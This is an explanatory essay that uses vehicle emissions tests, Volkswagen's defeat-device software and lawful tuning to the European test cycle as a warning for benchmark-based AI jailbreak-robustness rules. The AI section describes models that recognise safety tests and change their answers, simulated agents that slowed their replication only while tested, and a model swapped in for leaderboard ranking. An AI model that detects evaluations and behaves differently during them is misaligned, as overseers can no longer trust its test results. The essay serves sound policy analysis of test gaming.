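# Vehicle emissions tests and defeat devices as a warning for AI jailbreak-robustness mandates

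## How cars and AI safeguards are tested

A vehicle emissions test measures what leaves a car's exhaust under set conditions, and governments use the result to decide whether a model may go on sale. In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking US emissions standards. Volkswagen then admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that kept pollution low during the laboratory test and let it rise on the road. Specialists already knew that cars emitted more nitrogen oxides (NOx, the main pollutants in the diesel cases) in traffic than in the laboratory. Cheating software was only one reason for this, according to the European Court of Auditors' report *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

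AI companies train their systems to refuse harmful requests and measure how often attackers can get around the refusals. A government could write such a measurement into law, as governments did with exhaust emissions. Developers might then make their systems safer or only get better at passing the test, and the history of car testing offers evidence about which to expect.

### Type approval and the test cycle

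Type approval is an authority's certification, based on tests before sale, that a vehicle model meets the rules. Each EU member state has an approval authority, whose approvals hold across the EU. The authority accredits "technical services" to do the testing, sometimes on the carmaker's own premises. The technical service tests a prototype. According to a European Commission fact sheet, the manufacturer itself then certifies that each car it produces matches the approved type. In the United States, the EPA manages national emissions standards, and California sets its own, which several other states also use.

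In an emissions test, a technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn against a varying resistance while the car stands still. The driver then follows a test cycle, a published schedule of speed against time, while instruments analyse the exhaust. *How They Did It*, a study by Contag, Li and colleagues of the engine software in Volkswagen and Fiat cars, describes the American city cycle, which lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes). It covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour, with frequent stops and both a cold and a hot start. The protocol also fixes the laboratory temperature and the condition of the vehicle. The car passes if its emissions stay under the legal limit. The EU lowered its NOx limit for new diesel cars from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 0.08 in September 2015.

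Keeping NOx under the limit has drawbacks. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx but produces more soot. A catalyst that stores NOx fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must then run on a richer fuel mixture for a few seconds to clear it, which wastes fuel. A carmaker therefore benefits from running these controls less than is needed to meet the limit.

### Why regulators publish the cycle

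The driving cycles used in emissions tests are public. The EPA offers its driving schedules as text files that list the speed for each second, and the city schedule is part of federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Appendix I to Part 86*. One reason for this openness is fairness. Contag and colleagues explain that standard, public conditions let an independent party run the test and check the result.

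Standard tests also let people compare cars. The United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014) set out a worldwide laboratory test for light vehicles, intended to take measurements in a "repeatable and reproducible manner". A laboratory that repeats the test should get the same figure, and so should a laboratory in another country. Otherwise, a buyer or regulator could not tell whether one car was cleaner than another or had just been tested under easier conditions.

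Manufacturers also need legal certainty. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a US federal appeals court reviewed a crash-safety rule that required carmakers to prove their restraint systems with a test dummy. The department's specification allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The court found the test inadequate because carmakers face heavy penalties if a car fails, and without an objective procedure they cannot be sure that the department's results will match their own. It defined an objective test as one that gives identical results under identical conditions, based on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. The department had promised to investigate discrepancies and excuse carmakers whose own tests were sound, but the court called that promise illusory.

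Making a test repeatable makes it harder to keep realistic. The experts behind the worldwide cycle collected driving data from the participating countries, weighted the data by each region's share of the world's mileage, and cut them into idling periods and short trips. They shuffled the pieces into many draft cycles, chose the one that best matched the original data, and adjusted it so that cars could follow it. The result is still a small set of fixed speed curves. The regulation also allows fairly wide tolerances so that laboratories without the newest equipment can take part. Earlier, the US EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) had added a supplementary test because the existing one represented high speeds and hard acceleration poorly.

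A carmaker thus knows in advance which half-hour of driving the test will cover. Exploiting that knowledge is colloquially called "cycle beating", according to Contag and colleagues.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and a benchmark-based mandate

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with harmful requests. Safeguards include training that teaches the model to refuse and filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to give harmful help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold for "most" varies between studies.

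The usual measure of weakness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Testers often compute it on a fixed test suite, a set of inputs chosen in advance and applied unchanged to every model. Such a suite is one kind of benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or ability. The paper points out that benchmarks already have a role in the EU's AI Act, where they are expected to inform the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems and to help classify the most capable general-purpose models.

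A benchmark-based mandate would go further and make a score the condition for release. A hypothetical rule might require a model to refuse at least 99% of a listed set of attacks. If the list held 1,000 attacks, the model would pass if no more than ten produced a harmful answer, an attack success rate of at most 1%. As with the emissions test cycle, any laboratory could rerun the test, results would be comparable across models, and developers could find out before release whether their models would pass. The rule would fit the *Chrysler* court's idea of objectivity less well, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the rule would also have to specify how.

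The score would also cover only the listed attacks. Exhaust emissions add up over many ordinary journeys, so their average is a good guide to the harm. An average is less useful for jailbreaks because an attacker can search for an attack that works and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt may still leave a high chance that one of them succeeds.

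In January 2026, testing still fell far short of such a rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, described third-party testing as voluntary, mostly done under confidential contracts, and seldom longer than a few weeks. The standard for passing was often unwritten. The proposal also warned that written criteria could lead to "gameable box-ticking", which it attributed to Goodhart's law.

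Goodhart's law, as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Once a reward or penalty depends on a score, people find ways to raise the score without improving what it was supposed to measure.

### Four ways to pass a test

A product may pass a test because it has really improved, its maker tuned it to the test, it detects the test and behaves differently during it, or its maker submitted something other than what it sells.

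Car manufacturers made real improvements on a large scale by refining combustion and adding equipment that cleans the exhaust. The particulate filter, compulsory on diesel cars under the EU's Euro 6 standard, removes about 98% of the mass of soot and other particles, whether or not anyone is measuring. For AI, the nearest equivalent is repairing discovered weaknesses. Developers invite outsiders to report jailbreaks and then train the model further against them, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes. The safeguards have improved only if the model then also resists related attacks that nobody reported.

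Tuning to the test means improving results under test conditions more than results in use, without any device that detects the test. Between 2001 and 2016, official laboratory values for carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars fell by almost 31%, while emissions on the road fell by only an estimated 9%, the European Court of Auditors reports. Leeway in the laboratory procedure accounts for part of the difference. A similar gap can arise in a language model's results without anyone intending it, because published test questions end up in training data. Eriksson and colleagues recount that when Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from a coding-contest site in 2023, it regularly solved the easy ones posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones posted later. This suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers.

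Test detection means recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. Volkswagen's software did this by tracking time and distance travelled, among other things. It is the best-known example of a defeat device, the legal term for a part or piece of software that reduces emissions control in conditions met in normal driving, outside the exceptions the law allows. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several leading Chinese AI models recognise safety tests and change their answers, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. Unlike Volkswagen's detection routine, which engineers wrote on purpose, a model's ability to recognise tests may develop in training.

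A company can also submit a different product for testing from the one it releases, which requires no special software. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) opens with a case from April 2025, when Meta entered a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a leaderboard based on head-to-head comparisons. It briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick, and LMArena revised its submission policy. A carmaker could try the same with a specially prepared prototype. US regulations, in the copy hosted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, address this by excluding a test vehicle once a failure or repair makes its emission controls unrepresentative of production engines. An inspector can also buy a car from a dealer and take it apart, but an AI model usually runs on its provider's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that providers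 sometimes swap in a weaker version under heavy load without notice, and that outside evaluators have limited means of checking.

A passing score looks the same in all four cases, so a regulator needs other evidence to tell them apart. Measurements in ordinary use will show a gap between test results and normal performance, but not its cause. Changing the test slightly can expose tuning, unless the product detects that it is still being tested. Only testing the product that customers get can reveal substitution.

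### The Volkswagen comparison in writing on AI

Several authors have applied the emissions scandal to AI, and they differ on who does the cheating. In *Certified Safe*, it is the developer. The paper proposes that developers need a regulator's approval before deploying a highly capable model, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. It cites Volkswagen as a "cautionary tale" about enforcement because the company gave regulators false or incomplete explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them about the software. To guard against similar deception, the regulator would repeat a random or secret sample of the developer's tests, build private tests of its own, and protect whistleblowers. *Certified Safe* leaves open how serious a problem faked results would be. Its greater concern is "model substitution", in which a firm has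 one model certified and deploys another.

*Certified Safe* also argues that a developer will rarely risk cheating, because it must soon return to the same regulator with its next model. Volkswagen's record is evidence against this. Carmakers also need approval for one new model after another, yet Contag and colleagues found that the cheating spread over a dozen models and at least six years.

Other papers use the Volkswagen case to discuss AI systems that cheat their own developers. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI, uses it to name a category, "cheating the safety test". Its example is a simulation in which researchers tried to weed out fast-replicating digital agents by testing their replication rate; the agents evolved to replicate slowly only during the test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic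 Behaviour*, use Volkswagen to question what a clean test record proves. Suppose the odds are even that a coding assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code on a random 1% of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned drop below 1 to 20,000, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. But that calculation assumes the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real work. An assistant that could tell the two apart would pass all 1,000 tests whatever its aims, so the odds would stay even.

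Ferrara treats several kinds of test gaming, by both companies and AI systems, as AI versions of the defeat device, whether an engineer built them in or training produced them. Memorised benchmark answers count too, although a model can recall an answer without detecting that it is being tested. Ferrara's distinction between a test's stated criterion and its purpose is more useful for the invented 99% rule. The refusal rate on jailbreak prompts is one of Ferrara's examples of a stated criterion. The purpose of the rule would be to keep people from getting harmful help, including by attacks not on the list.

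## Volkswagen's defeat device and how it was found

Volkswagen's engineers could make a diesel engine clean enough to pass the American test, but keeping it that clean on every journey would have used more fuel and worn out parts. The cars at issue had to emit less than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile (0.043 grams per kilometre), about a quarter of what the EU's Euro 5 standard then allowed.

### What clean exhaust cost

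Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine produces extra soot, which collects in the particulate filter. As the filter fills, it restricts the exhaust flow and the engine has to work harder. About every 500 kilometres the engine must burn the soot off, which takes 10 to 15 minutes at an exhaust temperature that a car usually reaches only at full load. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which the New York Attorney General said Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load. The rules required 120,000 miles.

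The storage catalyst adds to the problem, because the rich fuel mixture that clears it also produces soot. Injecting urea into the exhaust removes NOx more effectively, but the equipment is more complicated and the urea tank needs refilling. In 2005 Volkswagen licensed a urea system from Mercedes. It was expensive and too bulky for compact cars such as the Golf and Jetta, and in 2007 Volkswagen cancelled the deal and announced it would use its own technology. Larger Volkswagens later got urea systems, and several reportedly injected less urea outside the test cycle.

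Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in January 2017. According to the statement of facts it agreed to, the cheating began when managers asked engineers to develop defeat devices because the diesel models could not pass the American tests without them.

### How the software recognised a test

All the cars in the scandal had the same type of engine control unit, the Bosch EDC17, a computer that uses sensor readings of temperature, pressure, speed and pedal position to control fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. Contag and colleagues studied Bosch's "function sheets", which document the software in diagrams, and reverse-engineered the code to work out how the unit detected a test.

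The software stored a single value, which was 1 in test mode and 0 in normal driving. In its documents, Bosch called this value the "customer-specific acoustic condition" (the customer was Volkswagen). The label ostensibly referred to the sound of the engine, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017).

When the engine started, the software set the value to 1 if a few conditions held. In one version, the coolant, fuel and oil each had to be between −50 and 140 °C, and the air pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level. Cars meet these conditions almost everywhere, so nearly every journey began in test mode.

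The software then checked for signs that the car was not being tested. Early versions simply left test mode a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point, or after a set number of engine revolutions.

A version from May 2007 added a comparison with known test cycles. A test cycle fixes the car's speed at every second, so it also fixes how far the car has travelled at any moment. For each cycle, the manufacturer could store two curves of distance against time, one slightly above the correct distance and one slightly below. The control unit measured the distance covered and the time since the car first exceeded a set speed. If the distance ever fell outside a cycle's two curves, the software ruled out that cycle for the rest of the drive. It left test mode once it had ruled out every stored cycle.

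On the American city cycle, for example, a car takes 31 minutes to cover 11 miles. A car that joins a motorway and covers 11 miles in the first ten minutes is far above the upper curve for that cycle, and a car stuck in traffic drops below the lower one.

The number of curve pairs grew from five in 2007 to seven in early 2009 and later to ten. Some of the later pairs were loose. One fitted ten test cycles, so it would have fitted many ordinary journeys as well. For three of the pairs, the software therefore also checked the steering wheel. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for about a second, the software ruled out those cycles too, because a driver on the road soon has to turn a corner and a car being tested on rollers does not. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four versions for the Volkswagen Passat, all apparently released on 3 December 2014,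 when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

### Why the software started in test mode

The software treated every drive as a test until clear evidence ruled that out. This made it less likely to mistake a test for an ordinary journey, an error that could make the car fail and lose Volkswagen permission to sell the model. The opposite mistake was less serious because it only made the car run cleanly for longer than Volkswagen wanted, using more fuel and producing more soot.

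A device built this way can be very crude. From 1991 to 1995, for example, General Motors programmed its Cadillacs to use a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. At the time, laboratories ran the test with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on could not be in a test. Many drivers also left it off, and their cars stayed within the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

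In the Volkswagens, the control unit switched from one set of stored engine settings to another when it left test mode. One function adjusted the small "pilot" injections of fuel before the main one. In test mode it added a fixed correction, and in normal driving it calculated the correction from engine speed. Other functions used the same value to change how much exhaust gas went back into the engine. In a Bosch function sheet from June 2005, the acoustic condition affected two subsystems, both concerned with fuel supply. By March 2009 it affected ten. Engineers had kept finding new uses for the switch over those four years, so it is unlikely to have been an oversight.

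### The firmware study

To find out how common the device was, Contag and colleagues gathered firmware images, which are complete copies of the software in a control unit. Many came from Volkswagen's website for repair shops, and others came from forums where enthusiasts trade files for retuning engines.

The researchers then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search the images without running them. It looked for places where the code read the values of two curves at the same point in time and checked whether the distance driven lay between them. It extracted those curves and compared them with published test cycles. It ignored the last 10% of each cycle because some versions switched to the dirtier settings just before the end, when the test would probably no longer register the change.

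The program successfully analysed 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926) of 963 images. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the others, the manufacturer had disabled the check by entering values that no journey could match. The researchers confirmed that the acoustic condition changed the settings for exhaust recirculation in 247 images.

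These figures count software versions, so 44% is not the share of Volkswagens that used a defeat device. Some of the 406 images date from 2016, after the scandal broke. Finding the curves in a file does not establish what a particular car emitted, and the researchers caution that other conditions may affect how the device operates. Their best evidence is that the stored curves match the official test cycles, which is hard to explain innocently.

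CurveDiff took less than two minutes per firmware image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test. But it could find only devices that resembled Volkswagen's, so the researchers had to find a simpler one, a timer in the Fiat 500X, by hand.

The Fiat also had a Bosch EDC17. Bosch supplied the hardware and the code, and each carmaker adjusted the numerical settings, including the curves, for its own models. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers had written any of the code. They concluded that Bosch had created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had switched them on. Their documents came from tuning websites rather than from Bosch, so they could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but they checked the key parts against the code.

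Felix Domke, who co-wrote the paper, later examined many more cars. *10 years of Dieselgate*, by Domke and Burger, describes work on dozens of control units, in which the suspicious logic usually turned out to be something a court accepted as a defeat device.

### The road tests

The people who first caught Volkswagen did not look at its software. They put measuring instruments in cars and drove them.

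The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an independent research organisation, wanted to know how diesel cars sold in the United States performed on the road. It expected them to do well. American limits were stricter than European ones, and the ICCT hoped to show Europeans that cleaner diesels were possible. The ICCT and the West Virginia University team that did the work were first in contact in November 2012, according to slides by team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000.

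Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust as the car drives. The team chose routes in California to cover the range of driving conditions in large American population centres. One car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through dynamometer tests at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*.

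WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for NOx and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worse car emitted roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. The BMW showed no comparable excess.

A chance defect was unlikely to explain such a large excess in two models with different NOx equipment, even though the sample was only three cars. The BMW's results also showed that a diesel could emit much less NOx on the same kind of road. The ICCT published the findings in May 2014 and passed them to CARB and the EPA.

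### Sixteen months to an admission

Volkswagen did not admit the cheating until September 2015. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the company told regulators for about a year that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions had caused the high readings. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall that was supposed to fix the problem. CARB tested the recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement. CARB then widened its tests, and none of the faults Volkswagen suggested could explain the results.

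The regulators also made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the emissions. In August 2015 an employee disclosed the software against instructions, and the company formally admitted to it in September. Volkswagen told the agencies that three generations of its cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

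On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation covering diesel cars with 2.0-litre engines from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that California had also sent Volkswagen a letter and that both agencies had opened investigations. A week later, Yacobucci (2015) wrote for Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software. In November the EPA issued a second notice covering further Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models.

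According to the EPA's first notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software's inputs included steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". Contag and colleagues later found all four kinds of input in the control unit's code, which supports the EPA's account.

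### Penalties, deaths and trials

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle civil claims in the United States. In April 2017 a federal judge ordered it to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. By June 2020 the scandal had cost the company $33.3 billion in fines, penalties, settlements and car buybacks.

*Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) reports on a study in which ICCT researchers and others attributed about 38,000 deaths a year worldwide to "excess" diesel NOx, meaning emissions above the levels permitted in testing. The estimate covers cars and heavy vehicles from all manufacturers, so Volkswagen's defeat device accounts for only part of it. Dawid attributes the excess to weaknesses in the tests.

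Prosecutions of individuals continue more than eleven years after the EPA's notice. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud. Two received prison sentences and two suspended sentences. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reported in November 2026 that all four see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, so the verdicts are not final.

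Martin Winterkorn, who resigned as chief executive in 2015, was originally a defendant in the same trial. The court separated his case over his health and has since provisionally halted it because he is unfit to stand trial. He has denied criminal responsibility. US prosecutors also charged him with fraud and conspiracy in 2018.

A fourth large trial was due to open in Braunschweig on 2 November 2026 against three former executives, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to develop the device or failing to stop its further development. One defendant was absent for health reasons, and the court postponed reading the charges. Prosecutors originally accused eleven people in this case but dropped proceedings against eight in return for payments.

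The fifth and probably last trial opened on 24 November, with six defendants. The charges concern more than nine million vehicles and include failing to stop their production and sale despite knowing about the device. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that four trials are now running in parallel and that the court has scheduled more than 150 hearing dates for the newest, the last in December 2028. The defendants are presumed innocent.

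### What the laboratory could not show

A laboratory could have repeated the official test on a Volkswagen any number of times and passed the car each time. The exhaust was clean during the test, so better instruments would not have exposed the defeat device. The *Chrysler* court wanted tests that give identical results under identical conditions, but software can easily recognise such conditions.

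The fixed schedule was a bigger weakness than the laboratory. If a technician had driven a very different pattern on the same rollers, the distance travelled would have fallen outside every pair of curves, and the control unit would have switched to its road settings. Small changes to the schedule might not have exposed the later versions, though, because their loosest curves allowed for many driving patterns and the steering check could not rule out a test while the wheels pointed straight ahead on the rollers. Driving on real roads triggered both checks.

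Road measurements revealed the gap but not its cause. European researchers had found a similar gap years earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured Euro 5 diesels on the road at an average of 0.62 grams of NOx per kilometre, over three times the limit of 0.18. In 2013 it warned that cars could detect a laboratory test. Neither finding exposed Volkswagen, because diesels in general exceeded the limit on the road. A car that cheated did not stand out, and its maker could blame driving conditions, as other makers did. Volkswagen also gave this explanation in the United States, where it worked for about a year.

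To establish the cause, someone had to confess or read the software. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, who led the firmware study, in UC San Diego's statement. The study took a year and drew much of its evidence from files that Volkswagen had made available to repair shops.

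## Lawful tuning to the European laboratory test

Carmakers could do better in the laboratory than on the road without software like Volkswagen's, because the European test left many choices to them. The effect of those choices is easiest to see in carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. A car's CO2 emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so anyone who records fuel purchases and mileage can check the official figure. Researchers express the gap as the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed that figure.

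### The old European cycle

Until 2017, European laboratories used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 km/h. It required little engine power, because the driver held a steady speed for long stretches, took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h from a standstill, and stayed at the top speed of 120 km/h for only about ten seconds. The room had to be between 20 and 30 °C, so the oil was thinner and the engine warmed up faster than on a winter morning. The air conditioning stayed off.

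The car also stood still for about a quarter of the test. A start-stop system, which switches the engine off whenever the car halts, does save fuel on the road, but this much idling made the savings larger in the laboratory than they were for most drivers. The ICCT (2013) pointed out that the designers of the NEDC had not meant it to measure fuel use or CO2.

### What the rules let carmakers choose

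Before the laboratory test, a technician measured how strongly the car resisted motion by driving it up to speed on a track, putting it in neutral and timing how quickly it slowed down. The laboratory then set the dynamometer to the same resistance. A car that rolled further on the track faced a lighter load in the laboratory, so manufacturers had reason to prepare the car to roll as far as possible. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2012) listed tyres with low rolling resistance, favourable wheel alignment, low engine friction and the properties of the track among the possible causes of low readings.

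Manufacturers could also improve the result by how they prepared the car in the hours before the test. An engine normally uses some of its power to recharge the battery. Charging the battery fully beforehand reduced this load, and the NEDC did not correct for the charge the car used during the test. The car also had to stand in the laboratory for several hours. Keeping it near the top of the permitted temperature range left the oil warmer and thinner, which reduced friction after the start.

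The procedure also let the driver deviate from the prescribed speed by up to 2 kilometres per hour, enough to make some accelerations gentler. The manufacturer could declare a CO2 value slightly below the measured one, because the authorities accepted the declared value unless the measurement exceeded it by more than 4%.

Independent testers who followed the official NEDC procedure could not reproduce the official results. According to TNO (2016), their readings differed from the manufacturers' figures by 20 grams of CO2 per kilometre, when the average new car was officially rated at about 120. The dynamometer test alone produced this difference, before TNO added the effects of the track measurement and the weight of the test car. Traffic and driving style cannot explain it, because both sets of cars followed the same cycle on rollers.

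The campaign group Transport & Environment estimated that such allowances added 5 percentage points to the gap in 2002, 15 in 2010 and 24 in 2014. It attributed about eight more points to equipment that stayed off during the test and three to technology that worked better in the test than on the road. The group wants stricter rules, but a TNO study for the European Commission also found a large effect. According to Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*, TNO concluded that at least a third of the officially recorded cuts in CO2, or 9 grams per kilometre, probably came from how carmakers handled the test.

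### How the gap grew

The ICCT began publishing regular comparisons of official and real fuel use in 2012. With no measuring equipment in the cars, it relied mainly on Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their mileage and the fuel they buy. It added records from leasing companies and fuel cards, along with road tests by car magazines and motoring clubs. Drivers vary widely, and those who log their fuel may not be typical, but this matters less for a trend across hundreds of thousands of cars.

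The gap rose from 8% in 2001 to 38% in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT: From Laboratory to Road*, a summary of the 2015 update. The testing campaign Get Real (2019) put it at 39% for 2017. An ICCT report by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, gives lower figures of 4% for 2001 and a peak of about 37% for 2016. These are probably lower because the newer series relies on Spritmonitor.de, where most of the cars are privately owned, and company cars tend to have a gap about eight points wider. Both sets of figures show a rise of 30 points or more in about 15 years.

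The ICCT found that the gap grew especially fast after 2007–2008, when several EU countries began to tax cars by their official CO2 value and the EU introduced a mandatory limit on each manufacturer's average. This timing suggests that the gap widened partly because much more money now depended on the test result. Drivers were also using air conditioning more, but such habits change slowly. The ICCT stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested manufacturers had broken the law.

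The gap grew much less in the United States over the same period, and the fuel figures given to American buyers were close to what they got on the road, according to an ICCT statement in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. American fuel labels correct the laboratory results for faster driving, cold weather and air conditioning. So a laboratory test doesn't have to mislead buyers as badly as the European one did.

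### What a growing gap does to a claimed cut

A car with an official value of 100 grams of CO2 per kilometre emits 110 grams on the road if the gap is 10%, and 140 grams if it is 40%.

Now suppose the manufacturer brings out a successor with an official value of 80 and claims a 20% cut. If the gap is 10% for both cars, road emissions fall from 110 to 88, which is also a 20% cut. If the gap is 40% for both, they fall from 140 to 112, again by 20%. A regulator could correct for a constant gap by multiplying every official value by the same number.

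If the gap grows from 10% to 40% between the two models, road emissions rise from 110 to 112, an increase of almost 2% instead of the claimed 20% cut. To cut road emissions by 20%, the manufacturer would have to lower the official value to about 63.

| Gap for the old car | Gap for the new car | Road emissions, old to new (g/km) | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 110 to 88 | −20% |
| 40% | 40% | 140 to 112 | −20% |
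| 10% | 40% | 110 to 112 | +2% |

Buyers face a similar problem because the gap differs between manufacturers. A car with an official value of 95 grams per kilometre and a 40% gap emits 133 on the road, more than a car with an official value of 110 and a 10% gap, which emits 121.

Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2009 and 2020 the European fleet's average emissions fell by 26% on the NEDC test but by only 12% on the road. More than half of the official improvement therefore did not occur on the road, though the fleet as a whole did better than the worst case in the table.

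### The replacement cycle

The European Union (2017) acknowledged that NEDC figures were "no longer adequate" in the regulation that introduced the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a laboratory test that the United Nations had adopted in 2014. The WLTP applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. Its cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers about 23 kilometres, with harder acceleration, a top speed of 131 kilometres per hour and less time standing still. It also removes some of the choices that the NEDC allowed, for example by correcting for battery charge used during the test and taking account of the weight of optional equipment.

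In 2017 the ICCT expected the WLTP to cut the gap roughly in half, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The reduction was larger at first. Díaz and colleagues found that cars registered in 2018 had a gap of 30% against NEDC values and about 8% against WLTP values.

The change of test also gave carmakers a temporary reason to want high CO2 readings. The EU set its CO2 targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a starting point based on manufacturers' WLTP results in 2020, so a higher starting point would make the targets easier to meet. In July 2018 the European Commission reported that, in an early set of WLTP results, manufacturers declared CO2 values that were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and in some cases 13% higher. It also found signs that some manufacturers had raised the measured values by switching off the start-stop system or starting the test with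 a depleted battery.

A manufacturer whose cars measured 120 grams could declare 125.4. A 15% cut from the declared value gives a target of about 107 grams, compared with 102 from the measured value, so the manufacturer would gain almost 5 grams without changing a car. EU legislators responded by basing the starting point on measured values. This stopped manufacturers from benefiting from inflated declarations, but not from tricks that raised the measurement itself.

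The inflated values also make the WLTP harder to judge. If declared values were 4.5% too high for all cars in 2018, the gap against measured values would have been about 13% instead of 8%. Some of the WLTP's early success may therefore have come from carmakers' temporary incentive to declare high values.

### What the fuel meters show

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance driven. Garages read the meters during servicing, inspectors read them at periodic checks if the owner agrees, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. The newest data set covers about 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024, according to the European Environment Agency. Tuning a car for the laboratory test does not improve these readings, because the meter covers every journey.

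Díaz and colleagues analysed the meter data for almost 8 million cars registered up to 2023. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap rose from 18% for cars registered in 2021 to 19% for those from 2023. Drivers' logs on Spritmonitor.de show a smaller gap of 11–12%, which rose similarly and then stopped growing in 2024. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported that an earlier Commission analysis had found a larger gap of 23.7% for petrol cars registered in 2021, but that analysis used a much smaller first batch of data. The gap has grown slowly under the WLTP so far and remains well below its peak under the NEDC.

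The gap also varies by make, averaging 9% for Toyota's cars over the three years and 26% for Renault's and Fiat's. Official values can still badly mislead buyers who compare these makes.

Between 2018 and 2023, the average official value for all new cars fell by 28% and estimated road emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official value fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by only 1%. The 1% is probably too low, because the ICCT based its estimate for 2018 on drivers' logs and its estimate for 2023 on fuel meters, which show a gap between official and road emissions 5 to 7 percentage points wider than logs do for the same years. The true fall was probably still much less than 16%.

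### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. The laboratory measures the car's emissions with the battery charged and with it run down, then weights the two results by a "utility factor", the share of distance that regulators assume the car will cover on battery power.

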